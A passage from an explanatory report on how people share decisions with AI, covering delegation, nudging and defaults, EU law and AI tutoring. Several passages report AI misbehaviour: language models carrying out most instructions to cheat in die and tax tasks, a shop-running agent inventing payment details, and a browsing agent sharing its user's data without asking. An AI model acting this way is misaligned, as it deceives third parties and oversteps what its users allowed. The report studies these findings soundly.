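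Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", the ability to assess what they know, but the workers' certainty ratings suggest that they had some. Among the images they kept, workers in the first group were right about 43% of those they rated 1 for certainty, 68% of those they rated 3 and 87% of those they rated 4. Their mistake was to keep the images they rated 3, on which the program was likely to do better. They also had no way to tell which images the program would get wrong, whereas the program's confidence scores matched its accuracy almost exactly.

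The shopkeeper could use this by letting the software place routine orders and pass the doubtful ones to her. That would only work if the software's confidence is as reliable as the program's was. It might also work less well in practice than in the experiment, where people classified all 100 images and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. Someone who receives only the hard cases might get tired of them or get worse at judging the easy ones.

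More recent studies cover AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps. Wheeler and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which 248 people used an agent for tasks such as booking flights and making online payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected how well user and agent performed together and how closely users' trust matched the agent's abilities. In another 2025 test, the AI company Anthropic let an agent run a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced items below cost and gave in easily to requests for discounts. Models have changed quickly since then, so a shopkeeper would need error rates for the version she uses, and new ones after each update.

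### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also ask a system for results they would be ashamed to produce themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard cheating task. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on, whatever the die showed. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed software to report for them. The table shows how many reported honestly or asked the software to do so.

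| How participants made their reports | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked example data for the software to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In the first experiment, with 597 people, those in the software groups had to delegate. In a second, with 801 people, they could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The rates among those who delegated were almost the same as in the first experiment, so the effect doesn't depend on forcing people to use the software.

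Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how plainly people have to admit to themselves that they are cheating. A participant who cheats with rules has to write "if the die shows 1, report 6", while one who uses a dial only has to turn it towards profit and can leave the details to the software.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and the researchers counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Someone who set it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and honesty also fell among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected.

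Later experiments used written instructions, which let the researchers compare software with human agents. In the die task, 390 people wrote instructions for both and didn't ask the software to cheat significantly more than the human agents. In a tax task, participants reported earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted software to declare slightly less of the income (82.9%) than human agents (85.0%).

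Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which now have successors, so these rates don't describe the newest models. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting. General reminders about fairness were much less effective for most of the models.

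A manager who delegates to software loses a check she may not have known she had, because an employee might have refused to do something dishonest. Suppose a landlord sets rent software to "maximise income", and it misleads tenants about how many other people want the flat. He never asked for that and might not have done it in person. As a precaution, he could write out what the software should do when honesty would lose him money. If he would be embarrassed to write an instruction down, he shouldn't use a setting that gets the same result.

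### What people say they want to delegate

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults who had experience with AI. The survey covered 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life, and each person judged one use from each area. For each use, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | Average preference |
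|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most averages are close to 2, "a moderate amount", but individual answers differed a lot. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers favoured handing over the whole task and 18.7% favoured handing over none of it. For mental health, 31.8% favoured no automation. Across all areas, only 15.0% of answers favoured complete delegation.

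People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. This worry falls under the value of deciding in the rule, although it also covers doing the task. Privacy concerns varied between areas but did not predict preferences once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Trust was by far the strongest predictor, but the same people rated trust and preference minutes apart, so the survey can't show that raising trust would make them delegate more.

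Wheeler and colleagues also asked how people would want the AI to do the task, and interpreted the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming one. The counts only partly support this reading. People asked for help or collaboration in about 66% of the answers and asked the AI to carry out the task in 48%, with some answers including both. They explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. The others may have taken that right for granted or not thought about it.

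Research on paid work has found a similar reluctance to hand everything over. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) audited 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary. The workers were stating a preference, not estimating what the technology required, so the gap doesn't show that they were wrong.

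Stated preferences can't show what people will do when a real system saves them an hour or loses their booking. Participants in Wheeler and colleagues' study imagined agents they hadn't used, and 62% already had a positive view of AI. Experience may change such answers. After participants in Köbis and colleagues' research had done the die or tax task themselves and delegated it to people and software, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find that most studies of health, legal and financial advice from AI also measure intentions or self-reported use, rather than whether people acted on the advice without checking it.

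Preferences also can't show whether delegating would be wise. The workers in Fügener and colleagues' experiment delegated as they pleased and kept images that the program would probably have classified better. Both surveys asked people about tasks in their own work and lives, but didn't ask patients, pupils or benefit claimants which decisions about them a professional should hand over.

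## Judging whether a prompt leaves the choice with the person

People who keep a decision for themselves still make it on a form or screen that somebody designed. Suppose a company offers its staff a dental plan for £10 a month, and each employee must answer yes or no on a benefits form. The company can nudge that decision by ticking one answer in advance, putting the plan at the top of the page or mentioning that most of an employee's colleagues have joined. To judge whether the choice is still the employee's, a reviewer needs to know how such prompts work, how strong they are and what the employee must be unaware of for them to work.

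### How prompts work

People often decide by simple rules, or heuristics, that use only part of the available information. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) explains nudges through these rules. One rule is to do nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed choice, and a default lets people follow it. Another is to take the first option that is good enough, which favours whatever comes first in a list.

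Parmer distinguishes being nudged from doing what the nudge favours. Suppose an employee sees "yes" already ticked for dental insurance, feels she knows too little about it and is about to move on. The nudge has triggered her rule of keeping the default when she knows too little. If she then remembers that her husband's policy covers her teeth and unticks the box, she was still nudged, although she didn't do what the nudge favoured.

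| Prompt | Why people follow it | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Default | It takes no effort and looks like a recommendation | The company may have preset what suits the company |
| Ordering | People stop at the first option that is good enough | A better option may be further down |
| Salience (making something stand out) | People weigh what they notice | A large "£10" can distract from a one-year wait for treatment |
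| Reminder | People forget things they meant to do | Repeated reminders can wear down someone who has already said no |
| Social comparison | Other people's choices can be informative | The others may have different needs, or may have followed the same default |
| Conversational advice | An adviser can answer the person's own questions | An adviser can also leave facts out and keep arguing |

Universities use reminders to get students to meet deadlines, and social media feeds prompt people through the order of posts. Following either prompt can be sensible.

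### What a default reveals about preferences

Suppose the company randomly gives each employee one of two forms. On the first, employees must tick "yes" or "no" themselves, and 40% choose the plan. On the second, "yes" is already ticked, and 70% end up with the plan. Because the company assigned the forms at random, it can attribute the 30-point gap to the form, apart from some chance variation.

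Some of the 30% of staff may not have noticed the box, some may have taken it as the company's advice, and others may not have cared about £10. Those who took it as advice had a reason they might well defend, so we can't conclude that all 30% have a plan they don't want.

The gap is also a net figure, the share of staff the default brought in minus the share it put off. If 5% would choose the plan when asked but reject it when it is already ticked, the default must have brought in 35%. In principle, the share it brought in could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, although it seems unlikely that many people would reject a plan because it was ticked for them.

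A third form, with "no" already ticked, would help. Suppose only 25% take the plan on that form. If nobody reacts against a default, the staff divide into three groups: 25% would change the answer to take the plan, 30% would change it to refuse, and 45% go along with whatever is ticked. The company has good evidence of what the first two groups want. When the form made people choose, the third group split into 15% of staff who took the plan and 30% who refused it. That counts somewhat against ticking "yes" for them, but a person who knows nothing about dental insurance may tick "no" just to avoid a monthly charge.

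To learn more, the company could explain the plan to enrolled staff after six months and ask them to choose again, with neither box ticked. A cancellation link would be a poor substitute, because the inertia that kept people in the plan would also keep them from using the link.

### How strong prompts are

A 30-point effect would be unusually large for most prompts. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in a nudged group scored higher than about two thirds of the people in the comparison group. The review also reported moderate publication bias, which occurs when researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that found an effect.

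In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) considered the bias severe and reanalysed the data with a method that corrects for it. The table gives the averages in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information, such as social comparison | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
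| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

"No evidence for nudging" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because the corrected data for all nudges together fitted an average effect of zero about as well as one above zero. The evidence counted against an average effect for information and assistance, but was inconclusive for structure. Maier and colleagues also found that effects differed between studies in almost every category, so some nudges may work even where the average is zero.

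*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that the correction assumed the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. But 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most do very little and a few do a lot. The published data can't show which explanation is right. For nudges that work in the intended direction, Replication Index calculates an average effect of 0.26 from Maier and colleagues' model and 0.37 with a different method.

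A designer can't use those two figures as a forecast, because she doesn't know in advance whether her nudge will work. Averaging only the positive effects always gives a positive number. Some of the figures in the data also mean little. The largest effect, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria where diners ate more when staff served them larger portions. Many diners finished their main course, so the amounts they ate varied very little, which inflated the result. For the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

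DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining the records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference, and most of the rest came from differences in the kinds of nudge tested.

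In a small trial, a small effect will reach statistical significance only if chance makes it look larger than it is. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) reported that the typical academic trial had 484 people per nudge and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. If the true effect were 1.4 points, the result of such a trial would be significant only if it measured an effect of about 4.4 points, roughly three times the true one. The nudge units typically had about 10,000 people per nudge.

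An effect of 1.4 points means 14 more people in every thousand, which can be worth having when a letter costs almost nothing. But neither average covers defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded them to keep the trials comparable, and noted that defaults tend to have larger effects. The company therefore shouldn't assume that its ticked box has as small an effect as a letter.

More recent reviews also put the corrected average near zero. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after adjusting for publication bias. One co-author, František Bartoš, also worked on Maier and colleagues' reanalysis. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses whose small positive average became indistinguishable from zero after correction. These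 reviews probably share many studies, and they depend on similar corrections. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* warns that a correction will mislead if it assumes the wrong amount of bias.

### Prompts that adapt to the person

Most of these averages come from giving everyone in a group much the same prompt. Suppose a message comparing staff with their colleagues raises sign-ups by 4 points among new staff and lowers them by 4 points among an equal number of long-serving staff, who dislike being compared. Sending it to everyone would leave overall sign-ups unchanged, but using software to send it only to new staff would raise them by 2 points.

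The legal scholar Karen Yeung called prompts of this kind hypernudges. *‘Hypernudge’* (Yeung, 2016) describes software that finds patterns in large amounts of data, uses them to shape what each person sees, and keeps adjusting as new data come in. Yeung distinguishes this guidance from automated decisions because the person still chooses. But what the person does becomes data for the next prompts shown to them and to people like them.

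When software selects the nudge, nobody may have approved the version that a given employee saw. On a paper form, somebody at the company picks which option to promote and how. Software set to maximise sign-ups might learn that a fourth reminder late in the evening works best, and it would count an employee who gave in and one who was convinced as equal successes. If a language model writes the messages, there is no fixed set of versions to approve beforehand. The company is still responsible, because somebody there chose sign-ups as the goal, decided which data the software could use and could have limited it to one reminder.

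Yeung gives a theoretical argument for why adaptive prompts could be powerful but doesn't measure how much more effective they are than ordinary ones. Software that tries 20 messages on small groups and keeps the best will often keep one that did well by chance, just as journals can select lucky results for publication. Before believing a vendor's figure for a winning message, the company should test that message on new people and compare them with a random group who receive no message.

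### The dispute over autonomy

Thaler and Sunstein's main defence of nudges is that every option stays open. They add that any form needs some layout, so its designer may as well choose one that helps people. If a form has the dental plan already ticked, an employee who doesn't want it can untick the box in a second. Being able to opt out is a weaker defence if she never noticed she had a choice.

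According to *The Transparency of Nudging* (Pajmon and Strle, 2024), the philosopher Luc Bovens objects that nudges use mechanisms that often lead people away from their considered preferences, and so reduce their control over what they do. The change in behaviour may not be against people's will, but it happens without their active consent and awareness.

Parmer takes this worry seriously but denies that a nudged person must be reasoning badly. In one of his examples, a company cafeteria puts fruit at the entrance and cookies under the utensils at the far end. An employee who takes an apple because it is tasty enough has followed a sensible rule, and she is still reasoning well if she can drop the rule when she sees a better way to decide. Parmer worries more that a designer can exploit good reasoning. An employee can reasonably assume that a box the company has already ticked suits most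 staff. If the company ticked "yes" because the insurer pays it a commission, it is using that assumption against her.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. Under their definition, the commission case counts as manipulation because the employee doesn't know what is steering her. These accounts lead to different advice for the company. If the default is wrong because it is secret, the company can fix it by being open, but if it is wrong because it bypasses her reasoning, a notice may not help. Parmer's account suggests that openness helps only if it covers the fact that makes her assumption false, which here is the commission.

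Parmer's version of the problem is also the easiest to investigate, because a reviewer can often learn from contracts and emails why the company ticked a box. Reviewers can rarely find out how carefully an employee thought about it.

### Whether disclosure answers the objection

Bovens distinguishes type transparency, where a government announces the kinds of nudge it uses, from token transparency, where people can recognise each nudge as they meet it. He considers type transparency insufficient, because subliminal advertising would be no more acceptable if the advertiser admitted to using it. Token transparency may be too demanding, because a notice about every design choice would overwhelm people. It also matters when people recognise a nudge. Pajmon and Strle use the example of fake cracks painted on a road, which drivers recognise only after they have slowed down.

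Defaults mostly keep working after they are disclosed, so they don't seem to work only because people fail to notice them. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are susceptible to nudges, reports that default effects persist after disclosure. One series of experiments asked people to imagine a university that had preselected their elective courses, much like the course software at the start of this report. The default was more effective when participants learned that the university administration had set it. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that people complied more with digital defaults when the designer disclosed them voluntarily. However, Pajmon and Strle note that disclosure has weakened nudges or made them backfire in some studies.

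The effect probably persists because people treat a default as a recommendation from someone who knows more than they do. *Emotion Beyond Bias* adds that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option, but not on whether the nudge is disclosed or whether the person decides quickly or carefully. These findings count against the idea that nudges work only on people who are unaware of them or not thinking carefully.

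A notice gives little protection against a bad default. The company could write "We have preselected this plan for you" without mentioning the commission, and perhaps gain sign-ups. The notice would have to say why the company preselected the plan, and even then a reviewer should check that staff read and understood it. Evidence from imagined courses is also limited, because participants didn't have to attend them.

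Whether people feel pushed is an unreliable guide to whether a prompt leaves the choice with them. In three studies reported in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, participants expected a hypothetical default to leave them with less autonomy than open persuasion would, but they didn't expect this of a message about what other people do. A company that wanted to avoid complaints could therefore replace a pre-ticked box with a misleading claim about what colleagues do.

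Pajmon and Strle prefer "nudge plus", which builds a moment of reflection into the nudge or involves people in designing it. The form could include a question beside the ticked box, such as "Does another policy already cover your teeth?" Unlike a general notice about defaults, that question gives the employee a reason to think about her own situation.

### Software agents respond to nudges too

If an employee who is tired of all this asked an AI agent to fill in the form for her, the form would still influence the answers. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) found that language models choosing between options in a table were much more susceptible than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighting. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but didn't remove this susceptibility.

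*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a web browser. The researchers sent 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated grocery shop. Each agent bought one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. For some agents the shop preselected a product, and for others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents that ignored the nudge would pick the promoted one half the time.

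| What the shop did | Agents with reasoning off | Agents with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Preselected a product | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled a product as having the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

More reasoning reduced the effect of the default but slightly increased that of the satisfaction label. Models also differed in ways the averages don't show. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, down from 84%, which suggests that the default no longer influenced it. Halimeh and colleagues report that both nudges affected the agents more than they had affected people in the earlier experiment whose design the study copied.

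The agents, however, had to buy food for a meal with friends and select their "preferred product" without any instructions about the user's preferences, such as a budget, diet or favourite brand. Choosing the product with the highest customer satisfaction is a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment therefore shows that a shop can steer agents whose users leave the choice open, but not that agents will abandon what a user has asked for. Many users will leave the choice open, though, and will pay for whatever the agent buys.

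Agents also encounter deceptive designs, or dark patterns, which *SusBench* (2025) defines as interfaces that mislead users into choices against their interests and intentions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to share its user's information for personalised advertising without asking her. A user can reduce the risk by writing down what matters to her and having the agent ask before it consents or pays. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites could also label preselected options in a form that software can read, so an agent can discount them.

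### Questions to put to a prompt

A reviewer of the dental form, or of any similar prompt, could ask:

1. What would a reasonable person infer from the prompt, and is it true? A ticked box suggests that the plan suits most staff, and "most of your colleagues have joined" may mean only that most of them left the box alone.

2. Would the company be willing to state its reason beside the prompt? If it would rather not mention the commission, the prompt probably depends on staff not knowing about it.

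3. What does the software maximise? If the answer is sign-ups, the reviewer should look for a limit on reminders and for some measure of whether the plan helps the people who join.

4. Can the company show exactly what this employee saw? With adaptive prompts, it needs a log of the version, the time and the data that led to it.

5. How much does the prompt change, compared with a random group who don't receive it? An average near zero isn't enough, because a prompt can have opposite effects on different groups.

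6. Do people who followed the prompt choose the same again once they know more and no answer is preset? If most of them drop the plan, it is hard to maintain that they chose it.

### The legal floor in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The article separately bans systems that distort behaviour in a harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

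This test is hard to meet. Software that repeatedly prompts an employee until she accepts a £10 dental plan may well impair her decision, but a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant. A box that somebody ticked by hand falls outside the test because it involves no AI system.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has no such harm requirement. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The European Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, such as giving one choice more prominence, asking again after a user has already chosen, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. But the article applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and exempts most small firms. It also excludes practices that EU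 data protection law or the rules on unfair commercial practices already cover.

Article 25 doesn't apply to the company's benefits form, because the form is not an online platform. Consumer law is stricter than either act about some defaults. For example, a shopper who paid for an extra because the seller had ticked the box in advance is entitled to her money back.

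## Dividing decisions between learners, teachers and software

Suppose a 13-year-old practises algebra with a tutoring program, which can pick her next exercise or let her choose. The program has data from thousands of other pupils, so it will probably pick better than she would. If a shopkeeper's software were likely to choose stock better than he would, he would let it place the order.

Unlike the shopkeeper, who wants the stock itself, the pupil solves equations only for what she will be able to do afterwards, and choosing exercises is how she practises noticing what she can't do yet. Suppose the program's choices save her 15 minutes an evening, or nine hours over a term of 36 evenings. The next year she studies without it and wastes 20 minutes an evening because she never learned to find her own weak spots. After 27 evenings she has lost the nine hours she saved, but a school that looked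 only at the first term would record a success.

Schools rarely look at the second year. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes this as a general measurement problem. Companies' records of AI use show people using the skills they have, but show little about whether they are gaining new ones. Experiments can measure those gains, but only for small numbers of people. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

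A pupil studying algebra is also learning how to learn. Researchers call this self-regulated learning, which means setting goals, choosing methods, checking how well they work and changing them. *Student Autonomy and Learning Analytics* (Weydner-Volkmann and Bär, 2024) connects it with learner autonomy, which the linguist Henri Holec defined in 1979 as the ability to take charge of one's own learning.

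Weydner-Volkmann and Bär also discuss an objection from German educational philosophy. An air conditioner regulates itself, but to a temperature somebody else chose. A student who works harder whenever a bar on her dashboard turns red may be regulating herself in much the same way, if the university decided that the bar should measure credits per term. Asking her to set the target herself may not help, because she may copy what everyone expects of her. Weydner-Volkmann and Bär take this objection seriously but answer that people always form their goals among other people's demands, so autonomy can't require the absence of outside influence. That seems right, since otherwise no school could support autonomy. A teacher can still ask whether the student is able to change the target, and whether she has learned enough to have a reason to change it.

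### What learners need

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people have three basic psychological needs. Balzan et al. use these definitions:

- Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly. A pupil whose need for autonomy is frustrated feels pushed in a direction she doesn't want to go.
- Competence is the experience of being effective and mastering things.
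- Relatedness is the experience of warmth and care, and of mattering to other people.

When a school supports all three, pupils are motivated more by interest or their own goals and less by pressure. Balzan et al. cite research that links motivation from interest or personal goals to better performance, and motivation from pressure to worse performance.

All three needs are defined as experiences, so "autonomy" here means something narrower than governing one's own choices. A pupil can feel willing while a program makes every decision for her. A student may also feel more competent than she is because a chatbot has polished her essay. A teacher can use a questionnaire to find out whether pupils feel pushed or lonely, but needs a test without the software to find out what they can do.

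### Four decisions and who could make them

Education software makes or prompts many decisions. The table takes four common ones and gives an example of each way to divide them.

| Decision | Software decides | Learner decides | Shared control | Control passes to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next exercise | It picks one from her past answers | She picks from the whole list | It offers three suitable ones and she picks | It picks at first, then comments on her picks, then leaves her to it |
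| When to get help | A hint appears after two errors | She asks for any help she likes | Her teacher limits the kind of help and she asks within the limit | The limit rises as she shows she can judge the help |
| Which course | It enrols her | She reads the catalogue | It ranks courses by aims she has entered and she enrols | An adviser approves her choices in the first year only |
| Who needs support | It puts her in a support class | She asks for support | It alerts her tutor, who discusses options with her | She gets the same data and learns to read it |

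Software can also set grades, as an algorithm did for English school-leavers in 2020, but a grade certifies a skill the learner should already have.

Teachers and students seem to like shared control. *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 educators and 90 students about AI assistants for programming courses. The most popular arrangement in both groups was for the instructor to set a maximum level of help and the student to choose within it. Very few in either group wanted the system to control everything.

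Educators and students disagreed about the kind of help they preferred. Among educators, 62% preferred indirect help such as hints, while 68% of students preferred direct answers. Yet both groups rated requests for the AI to write code lowest for learning value. Some students may know that the help they want when they are stuck isn't the help that would teach them most, which would explain why they accept a limit. Both groups most often put that limit at around a step-by-step plan. However, these are opinions about what would work, and many came from people with little experience. A third of the educators had taught for a year or less, and over half of the students had programmed for no more than six months.

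### Whether choice improves learning

Experiments on choice have had less clear results. Borchers and colleagues searched the papers of Learning at Scale, a conference on education technology, and found only one earlier paper with human learners' agency in its title. For that paper, Xie and colleagues built a website where people taught themselves the programming language Python. One group had a lot of choice over what to do next and information to guide their choices, another had the same choice without the information, and a third had the information but little choice.

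More choice and more information went with higher engagement and motivation, but not with better learning. Xie and colleagues attributed the lack of better learning to the burden of deciding. This is plausible, because deciding whether to study loops or lists next takes time that a beginner could spend studying them. But the extra choice may also have taught people something about planning their studies, which a Python test wouldn't measure. Choice that makes people keener to continue may still be worth offering on a website they can leave whenever they like, even if they learn no more.

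Shared control is meant to keep learners motivated while reducing the burden of choosing. Corbalan, Kester and van Merriënboer tested it in a small experiment with health sciences students (*Selecting learning tasks*, 2008). They separately varied whether the program adapted the tasks to each student's level and whether it chose the task alone or let the student choose from a set it had selected. Adapting the tasks helped students achieve more for the effort they put in. Sharing the choice made them more involved, on a measure that combined their performance with their effort.

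So the program could set a suitable level of difficulty, and having a choice could make the student more willing to work. This division is reasonable for the algebra pupil, who could pick one of three exercises in a few seconds. However, a combined measure can rise mostly because people try harder. The experiment also did not show whether students who share the choice with the program for a year become better at choosing alone.

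Participants in a June 2025 workshop at Marbach Castle in Germany suggested gradual transfer, in which AI has a narrow role at first and a wider one as learners and teachers gain skill and confidence (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*). Widening the AI's role is compatible with scaffolding, in which a teacher gives a beginner a lot of help and slowly withdraws it, as long as the learner gains more authority to decide how to use the AI. For example, a beginner in programming gets plenty of hints but may not have the AI write her code, because she couldn't tell whether it was any good. Two years later, she no longer needs the hints and can decide for herself whether to have the AI write code.

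The workshop's suggestion is expert opinion, and participants called for experiments on how to divide the work. Somebody would also have to decide when each learner is ready to choose her own exercises. If a program always picks them, nobody can see whether she could do it herself. It would make sense to let her choose alone on one evening a week from the start, and compare how much she learns from her own choices with how much she learns from the program's.

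### Help that does the exercise

When and how much to help is the most contested of the four decisions now that a chatbot can do the whole exercise. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, run in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a large high school in Turkey. The pupils had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

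*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the experiment's design. In the first part of a session, pupils worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. The researchers randomly gave some of them a chatbot as well. One chatbot, GPT Base, was much like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, GPT Tutor, used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions the researchers wrote with teachers' input, and gave hints without revealing the answer. In the second part, all pupils took an exam with no aids. The table compares both chatbot groups with pupils who had only their notes and textbook.

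| Chatbot during practice | Practice results | Exam results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

These are relative changes. If pupils without a chatbot had averaged 50 marks in the exam, a 17% reduction would mean about 41.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch. The chatbot's mistakes may have contributed, since according to PsyPost it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. The teachers' input may also have made GPT Tutor more accurate, so withholding answers may not explain the whole gap between the two chatbots. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school algebra, which would stop pupils practising wrong methods but also make copying safer and more tempting.

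GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm, but The Hechinger Report points out that the pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those who practised on their own. Their large advantage in practice disappeared when they lost the chatbot. A teacher who saw only the practice results would have ranked both chatbots above the textbook, although in the exam GPT Tutor proved no better than the textbook and the other chatbot proved worse.

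The same thing can happen to adults. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. Most had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

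The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz than the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin call this a difference of 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The effect is fairly large (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

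The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The loss matters particularly because a programmer who delegates to an AI needs this skill to catch its mistakes.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they had used it.

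| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

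People who asked the assistant only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher on the quiz. This is weak evidence for advising learners to do the same, because the groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may have understood more to begin with. An experiment could settle this by randomly telling some people to ask only conceptual questions. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as they could, for a fixed fee of $150. A trainee who will have to maintain the code for the next year has more reason to understand it. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what either group remembered a month later.

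*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among users with no link to two elite competitions, but not among users who had competed at that level. For newer users who reached the university competition, a larger shift towards the pattern went with better performance in settings without AI.

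The paper suggests that some people use AI instead of practising while others use it to practise better, and that a contest that bans AI selects mainly for the second group. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers fits this interpretation. But the Codeforces users chose for themselves how to practise, and the strongest competitors might have improved either way. The finding is most useful as a warning to teachers that two students can hand in equally good work done with AI when only one of them has learned anything. Teachers can find out which one by occasionally testing students without AI.

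### Reminders and risk scores

Schools and universities also use software to decide whom to contact and what to say. One student at the University of Washington Tacoma reported that mathematics made her anxious, and shortly before her next quiz the university's system pointed her to advice on managing stress. The message is considerate and costs almost nothing to send, but messages like it may not change what students do.

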